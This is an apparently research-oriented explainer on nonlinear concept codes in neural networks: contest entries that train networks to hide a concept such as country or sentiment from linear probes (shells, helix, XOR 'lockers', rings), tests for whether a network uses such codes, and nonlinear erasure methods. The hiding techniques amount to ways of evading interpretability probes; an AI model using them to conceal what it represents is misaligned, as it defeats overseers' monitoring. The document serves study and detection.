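The causal loss trains the network to do almost exactly what the effect measures, so a large effect is unsurprising. Exchanging the three channels between real texts is a stricter test, because it uses points the network produced. After the final stage (GFAL+), this exchange moved the country score by 4.4 in the sphere network and 7.2 in the helix network, about 92 and 128 times as much as it moved the other scores on average. Setting the three channels to zero for every text lowered the country output's AUC to 0.53 and 0.57, respectively. The later layers therefore got nearly all their information about country from the chosen shapes.

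GFAL+ added a second linear adversary and a correlation penalty for the other 61 channels only. The contestant wrote that this made country easier to read from those channels in the sphere network, but the table shows a slight fall, from 0.5758 to 0.5728. The linear AUC of the whole layer did rise, from 0.57 to 0.62. Both measures fell in the helix network.

Comparing the two columns also shows where the linear residual is. After GFAL, the sphere network's 61 other channels gave about the same AUC as the whole layer, so the three shell channels added nothing a linear probe could use. After GFAL+ they did add something, which suggests that the two classes no longer balanced exactly on the shells. In the helix network, the three channels added to the linear AUC at both stages. Its points also covered the spiral less evenly after GFAL, and uneven coverage can make the class means differ. (A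 spiral with three turns was harder still: the later layers could not reliably read it.)

Both adversaries were linear, so the 61 channels could still contain a nonlinear copy of country that a nonlinear probe might find. The network evidently made little use of any such copy, since zeroing the three shell channels brought its country output close to chance.

### What the losses contributed and what they cost

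The contestant added the shape losses separately, so the stages show what those losses did, but not which parts of GFAL caused the other effects. Presumably the adversary and the correlation penalty lowered the linear AUC, and the causal loss and tail fitting made the later layers respond to the shape. But hiding the linear code might have been enough to make the network use the shells, just as it was enough to make Fel and colleagues' residual networks use a nonlinear code. A run with the shape losses and anti-linear terms but no causal loss or tail fitting would test this.

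Performance fell mostly on the concepts other than country. In the sphere network, country's AUC was still 0.9996 after GFAL+. If the mean task AUC covers all eight outputs, the average for the other seven fell from 0.997 with the task loss alone to 0.963, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.3% to 3.7%. The same calculation for the helix network gives a fall in average AUC from 0.996 to 0.952.

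Hiding country shouldn't require this trade-off, because whether a text mentions a country is almost unrelated to the other labels. In BlueDot's network, linear probes at the puzzle layer detect the other seven concepts with AUCs of at least 0.995. The trade-off in the shell and helix networks therefore probably comes from how the losses interact in training, and different loss weights or a longer run might reduce it.

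### A code with an address

The contestant who found the bullseye designed a code in which the neuron that holds country changes from text to text. The code uses eight of the 64 neurons. Three other concepts (question, number and colour) form a three-bit address that selects one of the eight. The selected neuron holds country, its partner holds the opposite value and the other six stay neutral.

The partner is essential because, without it, a linear probe could read country perfectly. Country is coded as c = +1 or −1, and a neutral locker as 0. If the selected locker held c and the others held 0, the eight lockers would add up to c. With partners, they always add up to 0. Each locker holds c when the address selects it and −c when the address selects its partner, so if all addresses are equally common, its average is 0 whether c is +1 or −1.

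The trained network predicted country with 98.9% accuracy and the other concepts with at least 94.5%. A linear probe on all 64 neurons was 63.6% accurate. This accuracy isn't directly comparable with the sphere network's AUC of 0.57. It also doesn't imply that the class means differ, because some linear rule can beat 50% accuracy on any nonlinear code for a balanced concept.

A quadratic probe was about 99% accurate. The code is a set of XORs. Partner lockers have different addresses, so at least one address bit distinguishes them. Multiplying the difference between the two lockers in each pair by that bit, written as ±1 with the sign chosen to match, gives 2c for the selected pair and 0 for the others. The sum of the four products therefore gives country, and a quadratic probe can compute it as long as the address concepts are linearly readable in the layer.

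The network used the lockers. Rewriting the selected pair changed its country prediction 94.5% of the time, and setting all eight lockers to neutral lowered its accuracy to 50.3%. Six of the other seven concepts were almost unaffected. The exception was "body part", which the network had partly stored in the lockers too.

But rewriting a pair that the address had not selected also changed the prediction 28.7% of the time, which would not happen if the network used only the selected pair. The trained network may partly be adding up the products for all four pairs, which gives the right answer on normal texts without selecting anything.

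The contestant reports that training failed if any of its three goals was left out: accurate predictions, lockers that follow the code, and no readable copy elsewhere. In earlier versions, the network learned the lockers but kept nonlinear copies of country in the other neurons. Training adversarial probes alongside the network reduced these copies until a small neural network reading the other 56 neurons predicted country with 66.6% accuracy. The largest version that trained well and whose lockers the network used had eight lockers.

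### A ring that worked only in reserved dimensions

Another entry stored sentiment in a ring. Texts with positive sentiment were spread around a circle and the rest sat at its centre, so the two groups had nearly the same mean. The entry's designers placed the ring in two dimensions of the update between layers, which is the next layer's activation minus the puzzle layer's. To test whether they needed the update, they also tried a ring in two dimensions of the puzzle layer itself, and added a loss to equalise the class means in the rest of the layer. This ring formed too, and its radius predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy. But a linear probe on the full layer was still 93% accurate, and a stronger adversary damaged the whole layer.

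The designers blame redundancy. They say that the layer holds traces of sentiment in many dimensions it shares with other concepts, and that equalising the means leaves a residual that a probe can find after rescaling the channels. Suppose one channel has class means of +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005 within each class. The squared difference between the means is only 0.0004, so removing it would barely reduce a loss based on that difference. Yet the means are four standard deviations apart, and if the classes are normally distributed, the channel's AUC is 0.998. A squared-correlation penalty would detect this channel because it divides by the standard deviation. That may be one reason the sphere network ended with much less linear information about its concept, although the two entries also hid different concepts.

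A shared layer can have a smaller linear residual than this. BlueDot's own network keeps food, sentiment and country in the same plane, and a linear probe for country there has an AUC of 0.487.

In the update, the designers reserved two dimensions for the ring by blocking the other concepts' outputs from reading them. Texts with positive sentiment lay at a radius of about 0.87 and the rest at about 0.02. A linear probe restricted to the two dimensions was 32% accurate, while the network used the radius to predict sentiment with over 90% accuracy.

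Using linear probes, the designers could read sentiment from every layer they tested and from the full 64-dimensional update. This contradicts their description of sentiment as invisible to linear tools at every step. The ring hides sentiment only from someone who looks at the two reserved dimensions alone.

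## How can one test whether a model uses a concept that only a nonlinear probe can read?

If a nonlinear probe predicts a concept well, the layer contains enough information to work the concept out, but later layers may be unable to read it and the output may not depend on it. In Fel and colleagues' network with a linear head, a nonlinear probe recovered a concept that the head could not use. Early in training, the spherical-shell network's shells encoded country almost perfectly, but the network took its answer from other channels. Showing that the output depends on a nonlinear code requires an intervention.

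### A probe can compute the concept itself

Suppose h₁ is +1 for texts about food and −1 for the rest, while h₂ is +1 for questions and −1 for the rest. If all four combinations are equally common, the activations are the four XOR points, and a quadratic probe can predict perfectly whether a text has exactly one of the two properties. The network may never combine the properties, for example if one later unit uses only h₁ and another uses only h₂. A network that did hide a concept as an XOR could produce the same four activations, so no probe of these activations can distinguish the two networks. They differ only in whether the later layers respond to the product h₁h₂.

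Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, in the extreme case where the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Even a linear probe can find a concept that the network does not use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then fitted probes on images where the artefact often appeared with melanoma. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the artefact, yet the linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance across 18 concepts and classes. That share rose with the correlation between the artefact and melanoma in the probe's training data.

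### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorisation. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

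They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage may come from memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. A researcher looking for a nonlinear code should therefore prefer the smallest probe that finds it.

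A control can also expose a different shortcut. In one task in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), nonlinear probes predicted the usual colour of an object from the activations of six language models. The right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses for 82% to 88% of test objects, depending on the model. Control probes trained on shuffled colours scored 88% to 99%, and on every model the control did at least as well as the real probe. The test objects did not occur in the training data, so the control probes couldn't have memorised their colours. They succeeded because there are so few colours that ten guesses cover most of them.

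Other probes in the study passed this check. One probe for the first letter of a word scored 91.2% on Gemma 2 9B, while its control scored 34.6%. The model's output layer, applied directly to the intermediate activations, gave the correct letter at most 8.1% of the time. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the letter nonlinearly, but a linear probe trained for this task might also have read it.

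Nadaf mainly studied function vectors, each of which is the average difference between a model's activations with and without worked examples of a task in the prompt. Adding a function vector to the activations often makes the model do the task. In five cases, this produced correct answers even though no decoder could read those answers from the unedited activations. The vector may have caused later layers to compute answers that were not yet present in those activations, so these cases don't imply that the answers were encoded in a form every probe missed.

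The random labels have to preserve any shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

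*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task reflects only the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Accuracy on random tags also depends on the representation, because the tags are easier to memorise from a layer that clearly identifies each word.

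Control tasks also can't detect when the probe itself computes a simple function of real features. In the example with food and questions, the probe generalises perfectly to new texts and fails on random labels, even though the network never combines the two properties.

### Erasing the concept

Elazar and colleagues used two controls in their amnesic probing of BERT. Besides deleting random directions, they restored the erased label by attaching a learned vector for the true label to each edited activation and fine-tuning BERT's word-prediction layer. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any edit. If accuracy recovers once the label is restored, losing the label is enough to explain the drop.

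| Erased property | Directions deleted, out of 768 | After erasure | After deleting random directions | After returning the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |

The evidence is convincing for detailed parts of speech, where erasure did far more damage than random deletion and returning the label repaired most of it. The evidence is weak for grammatical roles, because deleting 738 random directions already ruins the model and returning the label leaves accuracy about 20 points short. Fine-tuning may also repair damage unrelated to the label. When the researchers supplied labels and fine-tuned without erasing anything, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original.

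Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, a linear probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property harmed BERT's predictions. The harm also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm when the word was visible, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the word was masked, compared with 0.25 points for erasing random directions.

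Amnesic probing can fail in two ways when the code is nonlinear. First, a linear eraser leaves the code intact, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the model ignores the concept. LEACE, for example, would not move the XOR points. Second, Elazar and colleagues reserve the method for concepts that a probe can predict, reasoning that a model can't use information when the probe is at chance. Fel and colleagues showed with small networks that this is false when the probe is linear and the layers after the probed one are nonlinear.

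A changed output can also mislead, because an edit strong enough to remove a nonlinear code may remove other information. In the idealised puzzle code, x = 2f − fc, the sign of x gives food and its size gives country. Suppose the output depends on food but not on country. Setting x to 0 erases both, so the output changes and the network wrongly appears to use country. Setting x to 2f erases only country, but it moves every text to a distance of 2 from zero. Real texts lie only at distances 1 and 3, so the later layers have never received such a value and may respond to it unpredictably.

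### Interchange interventions

A researcher can avoid inventing new values by copying the concept's value from another input. This is an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source and record its activation at the chosen layer.
3. Run the network on the base up to the same layer.
4. Replace the part of the base activation that represents the concept with the same part of the source activation.
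5. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts.

In the puzzle code, changing x from 3 to 1 for a food text adds a country and leaves food unchanged. Both values occur in real texts.

The hypothesis is a small algorithm with named variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of two-digit addition with a variable for carrying the one. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If the network uses such a variable, copying its value from the source should change the base answer to 81. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how closely the network's outputs match the algorithm's after such swaps. A score of 1 means they always match.

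Step 4 requires knowing which part of the activation represents the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns this. It rotates the base and source activations, replaces the base's first k coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. The researcher chooses k by hand in the original method, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to learn it.

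A perfect score can still leave it unclear which concept the model uses. *Finding Alignments* reports perfect alignments for a variable that records whether one word's meaning entails another's, but closer inspection showed that the representation could be split into parts that recorded which words were present.

### Why a nonlinear code needs a curved edit

No rotation can isolate the concept in the XOR code. Take (+1, +1), where the concept is absent, as the base, and swap one direction with each of the two points where it is present, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Both swaps should make the product h₁h₂ negative. If the direction is at an angle θ to the h₁ axis, the products after the swaps are

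(1 − sin 2θ) cos 2θ and −(1 − sin 2θ) cos 2θ.

One is the negative of the other, so at most one swap can succeed. Swapping both dimensions would work, but it copies everything in the plane, including any other concept that h₁ or h₂ represents.

The solution is to describe each point by h₁ and the product h₁h₂. The researcher replaces the base's product with the source's, keeps h₁, and divides the new product by h₁ to get h₂. For example, if the base is (+1, +1) and the source's product is −1, the result is (+1, −1). This edit always produces one of the four real points.

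The disc and ring show what happens when an edit leaves the surface where real activations lie. Suppose the base is (2, 0) and the source is (0, 2). Both are on the ring, where the concept is absent, so swapping the concept should change nothing. Swapping h₁ moves the base to (0, 0), the centre of the disc, and the network classifies the concept as present. Swapping h₂ moves it to (2, 2), where no real activation lies. Swapping the distance from the centre while keeping the angle correctly leaves the base at (2, 0). The contestants who tested the puzzle's bullseye used this kind of edit.

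Moving activations off the surface where they normally lie isn't always harmful. *Parasite Features* recounts a distinction from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). The change is harmless if it involves only directions that the later layers ignore. It is pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on normal inputs, because the output then reflects a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

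### The non-linear representation dilemma

If the shape of the code is unknown, an obvious next step is to replace the rotation in DAS with a flexible nonlinear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map makes the test meaningless. Any invertible function can then serve as the map, and any network matches any algorithm that solves its task, under five assumptions:

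1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Every input produces a different activation at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

For example, suppose a network reports whether a text names a country. An absurd algorithm for this task would store whether the text has an odd or even number of letters, then report the right answer only if the stored value is correct. This algorithm is always right unless someone swaps in the wrong value, in which case it reports the opposite.

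A network that never counts letters can still pass every interchange intervention for whether a text has an odd or even number of them. Since every text has its own activation, the map from activations to this variable can act as a lookup table that labels each activation "odd" or "even". When an intervention swaps in the other value, the table's entry for the base text with that new value is an activation that makes the network give the opposite answer. Such an activation exists because every output can be reached from some activation. The network passes because the map computes the variable for it, as an overly powerful probe would.

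Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps, comparing rotations with reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear. One task was to label each of two pairs of vectors "same" or "different" and decide whether the labels match. With rotations, accuracy for a sensible algorithm fell sharply at the third layer of a small trained network. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated which layers held the variable. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

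The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's inner variable records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the first step. A rotation came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the eight-layer map's matches from before the model had learned it.

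A rotation will miss a nonlinear code, but a flexible map may find one that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and they note that researchers never settled the same question in the earlier debate over probes.

### Do the maps generalise?

Some maps that exist in theory are hard to learn. For one algorithm, which copies the first vector, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. In the sentence task, maps trained on one set of names generalised to new sentences with those names but scored poorly on sentences with entirely different names. An ordinary split into training and test data would therefore not have revealed the problem.

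In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem, and even that a network "implements" every algorithm that some map can match to it. But they argue that an implementation explains the network's behaviour only if it generalises, meaning that it helps to predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the map. For a hidden country code, that could mean fitting the map on texts about European countries and testing it on texts about Asian ones, for which a lookup table would have no entries.

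They also draw on a philosophical account in which something represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the representation can be wrong. This suggests a test that doesn't require editing activations. When the network wrongly reports that a text names no country, the text's activation should lie among those of texts that name no country. If it lies among those of texts that do name one, the error arose after this layer or the network was using other information.

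The dilemma is less severe when a researcher fixes the edit before looking at its effects. DAS trains its map on the network's outputs, so a flexible map can learn to produce the right answers itself. An edit such as "change the distance from the centre and keep the angle" leaves almost nothing to adjust. The researcher can fit the centre and the two distances using only activations and labels, so the outputs provide an independent test. This works when the network's designers chose the shape of the code, or when the code is simple enough to plot. Researchers have less basis for choosing an edit in large pretrained language models, and in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which such a model held a causal variable in a nonlinear code.

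### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* shows that even a linear map can connect a concept to an output that doesn't depend on it. Suppose h₁ is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. Suppose also that h₂ is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and its sign determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are". The invertible linear map u = h₁, v = h₂ − h₁ then gives new coordinates for each activation.

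If "man", at (−1, −1), is the base and "woman", at (+1, −1), is the source, swapping u and keeping v = 0 gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so the network predicts "are". With the roles reversed, h₂ becomes −3 and the network predicts "is". Swaps between a masculine and a feminine singular subject therefore support the false hypothesis that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Checking that the edit stays on the surface wouldn't reliably reveal the error, because (+1, +1) is the ordinary activation for "women". Changing h₁ while holding h₂ fixed would show that the hypothesis is false, because the output doesn't change.

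The researchers found this pattern in Pythia 1B for gender and verb number, and in Llama 3.1 8B for carrying the one. In the Llama model, their map controlled the tens digit in a way that rotations could not. But when they deleted the two-dimensional subspace the map used, addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average. Addition evidently didn't need that subspace, although language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

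They also moved activations to points all over the subspace and recorded the output at each one. The model does use whether a subject is singular or plural, and for that concept the unedited activations of each class lay in the region that produces that class's output. For the spurious concepts, all the unedited activations lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the swaps moved them out of that region.

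Researchers disagree about whether every edit that involves a direction later layers ignore is unfaithful. *Parasite Features* cites an argument, made in reply to earlier work of this kind, that a genuine code can partly overlap with such directions. A test of whether the network needs the code is therefore stronger evidence than the geometry of the edit alone.

### A sequence of tests

For a concept that linear probes supposedly can't read, a researcher could proceed as follows:

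1. Refit linear probes on new data. If they find a linear residual, apply a fresh LEACE eraser at the layer and check whether the output still follows the concept. If it does, the network doesn't need the residual.
2. Train small nonlinear probes, with shuffled labels as a control. Repeat this on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy does equally well, as it did in Fel and colleagues' experiments, training need not have created the code.
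3. Choose the edit using only activations and labels, and write down which outputs should change.
4. Swap the code between real inputs, including some with words that played no part in choosing the edit. Swaps between inputs with the same concept value should change nothing, and outputs for unrelated concepts should stay the same. Compare the edited activations with real ones to see whether they have left the surface.
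5. Break the link between the code and the input by giving each input the code of another, chosen at random. If the network depends on the code, its output should predict the concept no better than chance. Unlike setting the code to zero or to its average, this uses only values that occur naturally.
6. Check whether the code also predicts the network's mistakes on unedited inputs.

The table gives the most likely reading of the main combinations.

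| Does the nonlinear probe beat its controls? | Do swaps change the output as predicted? | Does randomising the code remove the concept from the output? | Most likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Not tested | Not tested | The concept is gone, or the probe is too weak to find it |
| Yes | No | No | The information is present, but the network doesn't use this code |
| Yes | Yes | No | The edit can steer the output, but the network has another copy of the concept or the edit exploits a spurious pathway |
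| Yes | No | Yes | The network needs something in the edited part, but the researcher has misdescribed the code |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network uses this code at this layer, for inputs like those tested |

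## Can an objective also block nonlinear readers, and what does that cost?

A training objective or an eraser can also target nonlinear probes. If it makes the activations statistically independent of the concept, no probe can recover the concept from them, but no later layer can either. Several methods come close to independence on standard tests, some with little loss of other information, but none is guaranteed to reach it through training.

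### From equal means to independence

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the equal-means theorem to polynomial probes. If the average of every product of up to N channels is the same with and without the concept, no polynomial probe of degree N can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. The proof follows the linear one, because the probe's average score depends only on those averages. For N = 2, the condition is that the two classes have equal means and equal covariances, and no quadratic probe can then beat a constant guess.

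HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, covers a much wider range of functions. It starts from a kernel k(h, h′), which scores how similar two activations are. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(h), possibly infinitely long, such that k(h, h′) is the dot product of φ(h) and φ(h′). HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between these features and the features of the label. Its meaning depends on the kernel:

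- With k(h, h′) = h·h′, the features are the channels themselves, so an HSIC of zero means equal class means.
- With k(h, h′) = (h·h′ + 1)², they include all squares and products of channels, so zero means equal means and covariances.
- With the Gaussian kernel exp(−|h − h′|²/σ²), HSIC is zero only if h and z are independent.

When a concept has two classes and its label is coded as 0 or 1 and used without a feature map, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² times the squared distance between the class means of φ(h), where p is the proportion of examples in one class. The distance itself is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which some erasers minimise instead.

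Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function of h can have with the concept. If it equals ρ, no probe can explain more than ρ² of the label's variance, and a probe's accuracy on a balanced concept is at most (1 + ρ)/2. For ρ = 0.1, that limit is 55%.

| Target | Probes it defeats | Example that meets it but not the next target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal means | Linear | h is ±1 with the concept and ±3 without it |
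| Equal means and covariances | Quadratic | h is ±1 with the concept; without it, h is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise |
| Zero HSIC with a Gaussian kernel | All | None |
| Zero maximal correlation | All | None |
| Full independence | All | – |

In the second example, h² averages 1 in both classes, so a quadratic probe gains nothing from it. But h⁴ − 2h² is −1 whenever the concept is present and 0 whenever it is absent, so a quartic probe can separate the classes.

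The last three targets are equivalent when the measures are exactly zero, but they differ when a measure is only small, which is all that training can achieve. For example, suppose h is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the concept is present whenever the third decimal digit of h is odd. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5 is much wider than the intervals where the digit is constant, so the squared MMD is about 0.000002, compared with close to 2 for two classes far apart. The maximal correlation is still 1, because the digit determines the concept.

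A small maximal correlation is a stronger guarantee, but it still permits rare leaks. Suppose h reveals the label on one input in 1,000 and is 0 on the rest. Then the maximal correlation ρ is about 0.03, and the best probe for a balanced concept is right only 50.05% of the time, but it is always right on the inputs where h reveals the label. If the concept is a patient's medical history, being one of those inputs could matter more to the patient than the probe's average accuracy.

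### Equalising covariances can backfire

Quirke and Belrose also derive an eraser for the second target, called quadratic LEACE. It applies a different linear map to each class, chosen to give all classes the same mean and covariance with the smallest average change. It therefore needs the label of every input it edits.

Quadratic LEACE can make a concept easier for a nonlinear probe to detect. Suppose a single channel h is ±1 when the concept is present, and when it is absent h is 0 half the time and ±1 otherwise. The best probe is 75% accurate, because ±1 occurs in both classes. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.71, and quadratic LEACE rescales both to their average, 0.85. The values become ±0.85 with the concept and 0 or ±1.21 without it. (These are the values from the table's second example, multiplied by 0.85.) No value now occurs in both classes, so a nonlinear probe can be perfectly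 accurate. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns of the same risk for its own label-dependent eraser.

Quirke and Belrose tested whether networks learn to exploit such traces. They erased the class labels from image datasets and trained new networks on the edited images. The table gives their measure of difficulty on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, with normalised pixels. This measure is the area under the curve of validation loss against the amount of training data, so lower means easier to learn.

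| Network | Unedited images | LEACE | Quadratic LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2, a vision transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Swin and ConvNeXt at first learned more slowly after quadratic LEACE than after any other edit. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss fell sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Backfiring also occurred in plain networks with two or three layers on another dataset, so it doesn't require a sophisticated architecture.

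Another version ignores the label and deletes the directions in which the class covariances differ most. Because it is a function of h alone, it can't add information about the concept, so it can't backfire in the same way. But it leaves some quadratic information, and in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it includes a LEACE step.

### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

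An obvious way to build a nonlinear eraser is to apply a linear one to the features φ(h). Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues did this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) using R-LACE, which searches for a direction whose deletion defeats the best linear predictor. They approximated each kernel with 1,024 features and deleted one direction. A small neural network then produced ordinary activations whose features were as close as possible to the edited ones.

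Before erasure, classifiers using any of the kernels could predict gender from GloVe word vectors with over 99% accuracy. After erasure, classifiers using the same kernel and settings as the erasure method were 59% accurate for polynomial kernels and 69% accurate for Gaussian ones, averaged over settings. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings was 98% accurate, and a neural network with one hidden layer was 97% accurate whichever kernel was used for erasure.

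If the small network could match the edited features exactly, equal feature means under a Gaussian kernel would imply that the activations are independent of the concept. Usually no activation has exactly those features, so the match is approximate and other probes can detect what remains of the concept. The edit reduced profession accuracy on biographies encoded by BERT only from 76.9% to 74.2%, but the GloVe results suggest that it also removed little of the information a nonlinear probe uses.

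### Spreading the classes out

FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), and its successor KRaM train a network to edit the activations so that examples of the same class move apart. Both measure spread with the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision ε. For n edited activations with d channels, stacked as the rows of a matrix A, it is

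R(A) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) AA′).

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, define a second quantity, R_within, by setting the entries of AA′ that pair examples from different classes to zero. KRaM maximises

R_within − λ|R(A) − b|,

where b is the value of R for the original activations. Without the second term, the whole space could expand while the classes stayed apart. If the training instead shrank R(A), all the activations would collapse together and lose their other information.

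A high value of this objective doesn't guarantee erasure. Multiplying every edited activation in one class by −1 changes neither R_within nor R(A), so the objective stays the same. But if the concept had been fully erased and the activations had a nonzero mean, this flip would give the classes opposite means, so a linear probe could tell them apart.

KRaM strongly reduced a nonlinear probe's ability to detect gender in GloVe word vectors. The probe was 52.6% accurate after KRaM, compared with 95.5% after R-LACE. But the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.48, so the edit removed much more than gender. FaRM also requires choosing the depth of its editing network, which needed four layers on some datasets and seven on another, and its creators had no principled way to choose.

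### Matching the two distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) proposes LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the MMD between the classes while keeping a number of dimensions the researcher chooses. A low MMD can still leave a small difference between the class means, so a second version deletes the LEACE directions first. On GloVe, this version kept 125 of 300 dimensions and lowered the nonlinear probe's accuracy to 51.8%. The correlation with human ratings was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for KRaM in the same test.

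A projection can remove a nonlinear code only by deleting dimensions that contain it. In the disc and ring, the two classes have different distributions along every line through the centre, so LEOPARD would have to delete the whole plane. This may be why LEOPARD hid an author's dialect in tweet activations less well than KRaM did. With 15 dimensions left after LEOPARD, a probe still predicted dialect with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7% after KRaM. Sentiment accuracy was also lower after LEOPARD (70.2% against 73.9%).

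### Minimising dependence directly

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that works in rounds. Each round trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the output's HSIC with the original activations high, and with task labels too if they are available. The method then finds functions of the output that have no covariance with the concept's features but covary strongly with the information it should keep, and passes these to the next round.

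Measuring after every round gives a curve of task accuracy against protection. Akbari and colleagues measured protection at each point with the most accurate of several nonlinear probes. Probe accuracy fell to chance on biographies and on two tweet tasks, where the best earlier methods had left it 8 to 14 points above chance. The loss of task accuracy varied with the model. When they used profession labels to erase gender from the activations, profession accuracy fell only mildly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B but clearly more for BERT. Skewed data made the trade-off worse, for example when 80% of the happy tweets were in one dialect.

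*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) objects to using HSIC to measure how much information survives. Rescaling an activation changes HSIC but not the information it contains, so maximising HSIC can favour a convenient geometry over a more informative code. The paper's method minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(e(h), z),

where e(h) is the erased activation. A decoder reconstructs h from e(h) and the true label z. Since the decoder receives the concept separately, e(h) doesn't need to contain it.

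On the XOR points, the encoder could keep h₁ and discard h₂. The decoder would set h₂ = h₁ when the concept is absent and h₂ = −h₁ when it is present. The concept is one of the two bits of information in the four points, and e(h) keeps the other.

The paper proves that if reconstruction is perfect and e(h) is independent of z, no other function of h that is independent of z retains more information about h. The theorem assumes that h combines the concept with other information independent of it. It doesn't show that training achieves perfect reconstruction or makes e(h) independent of z.

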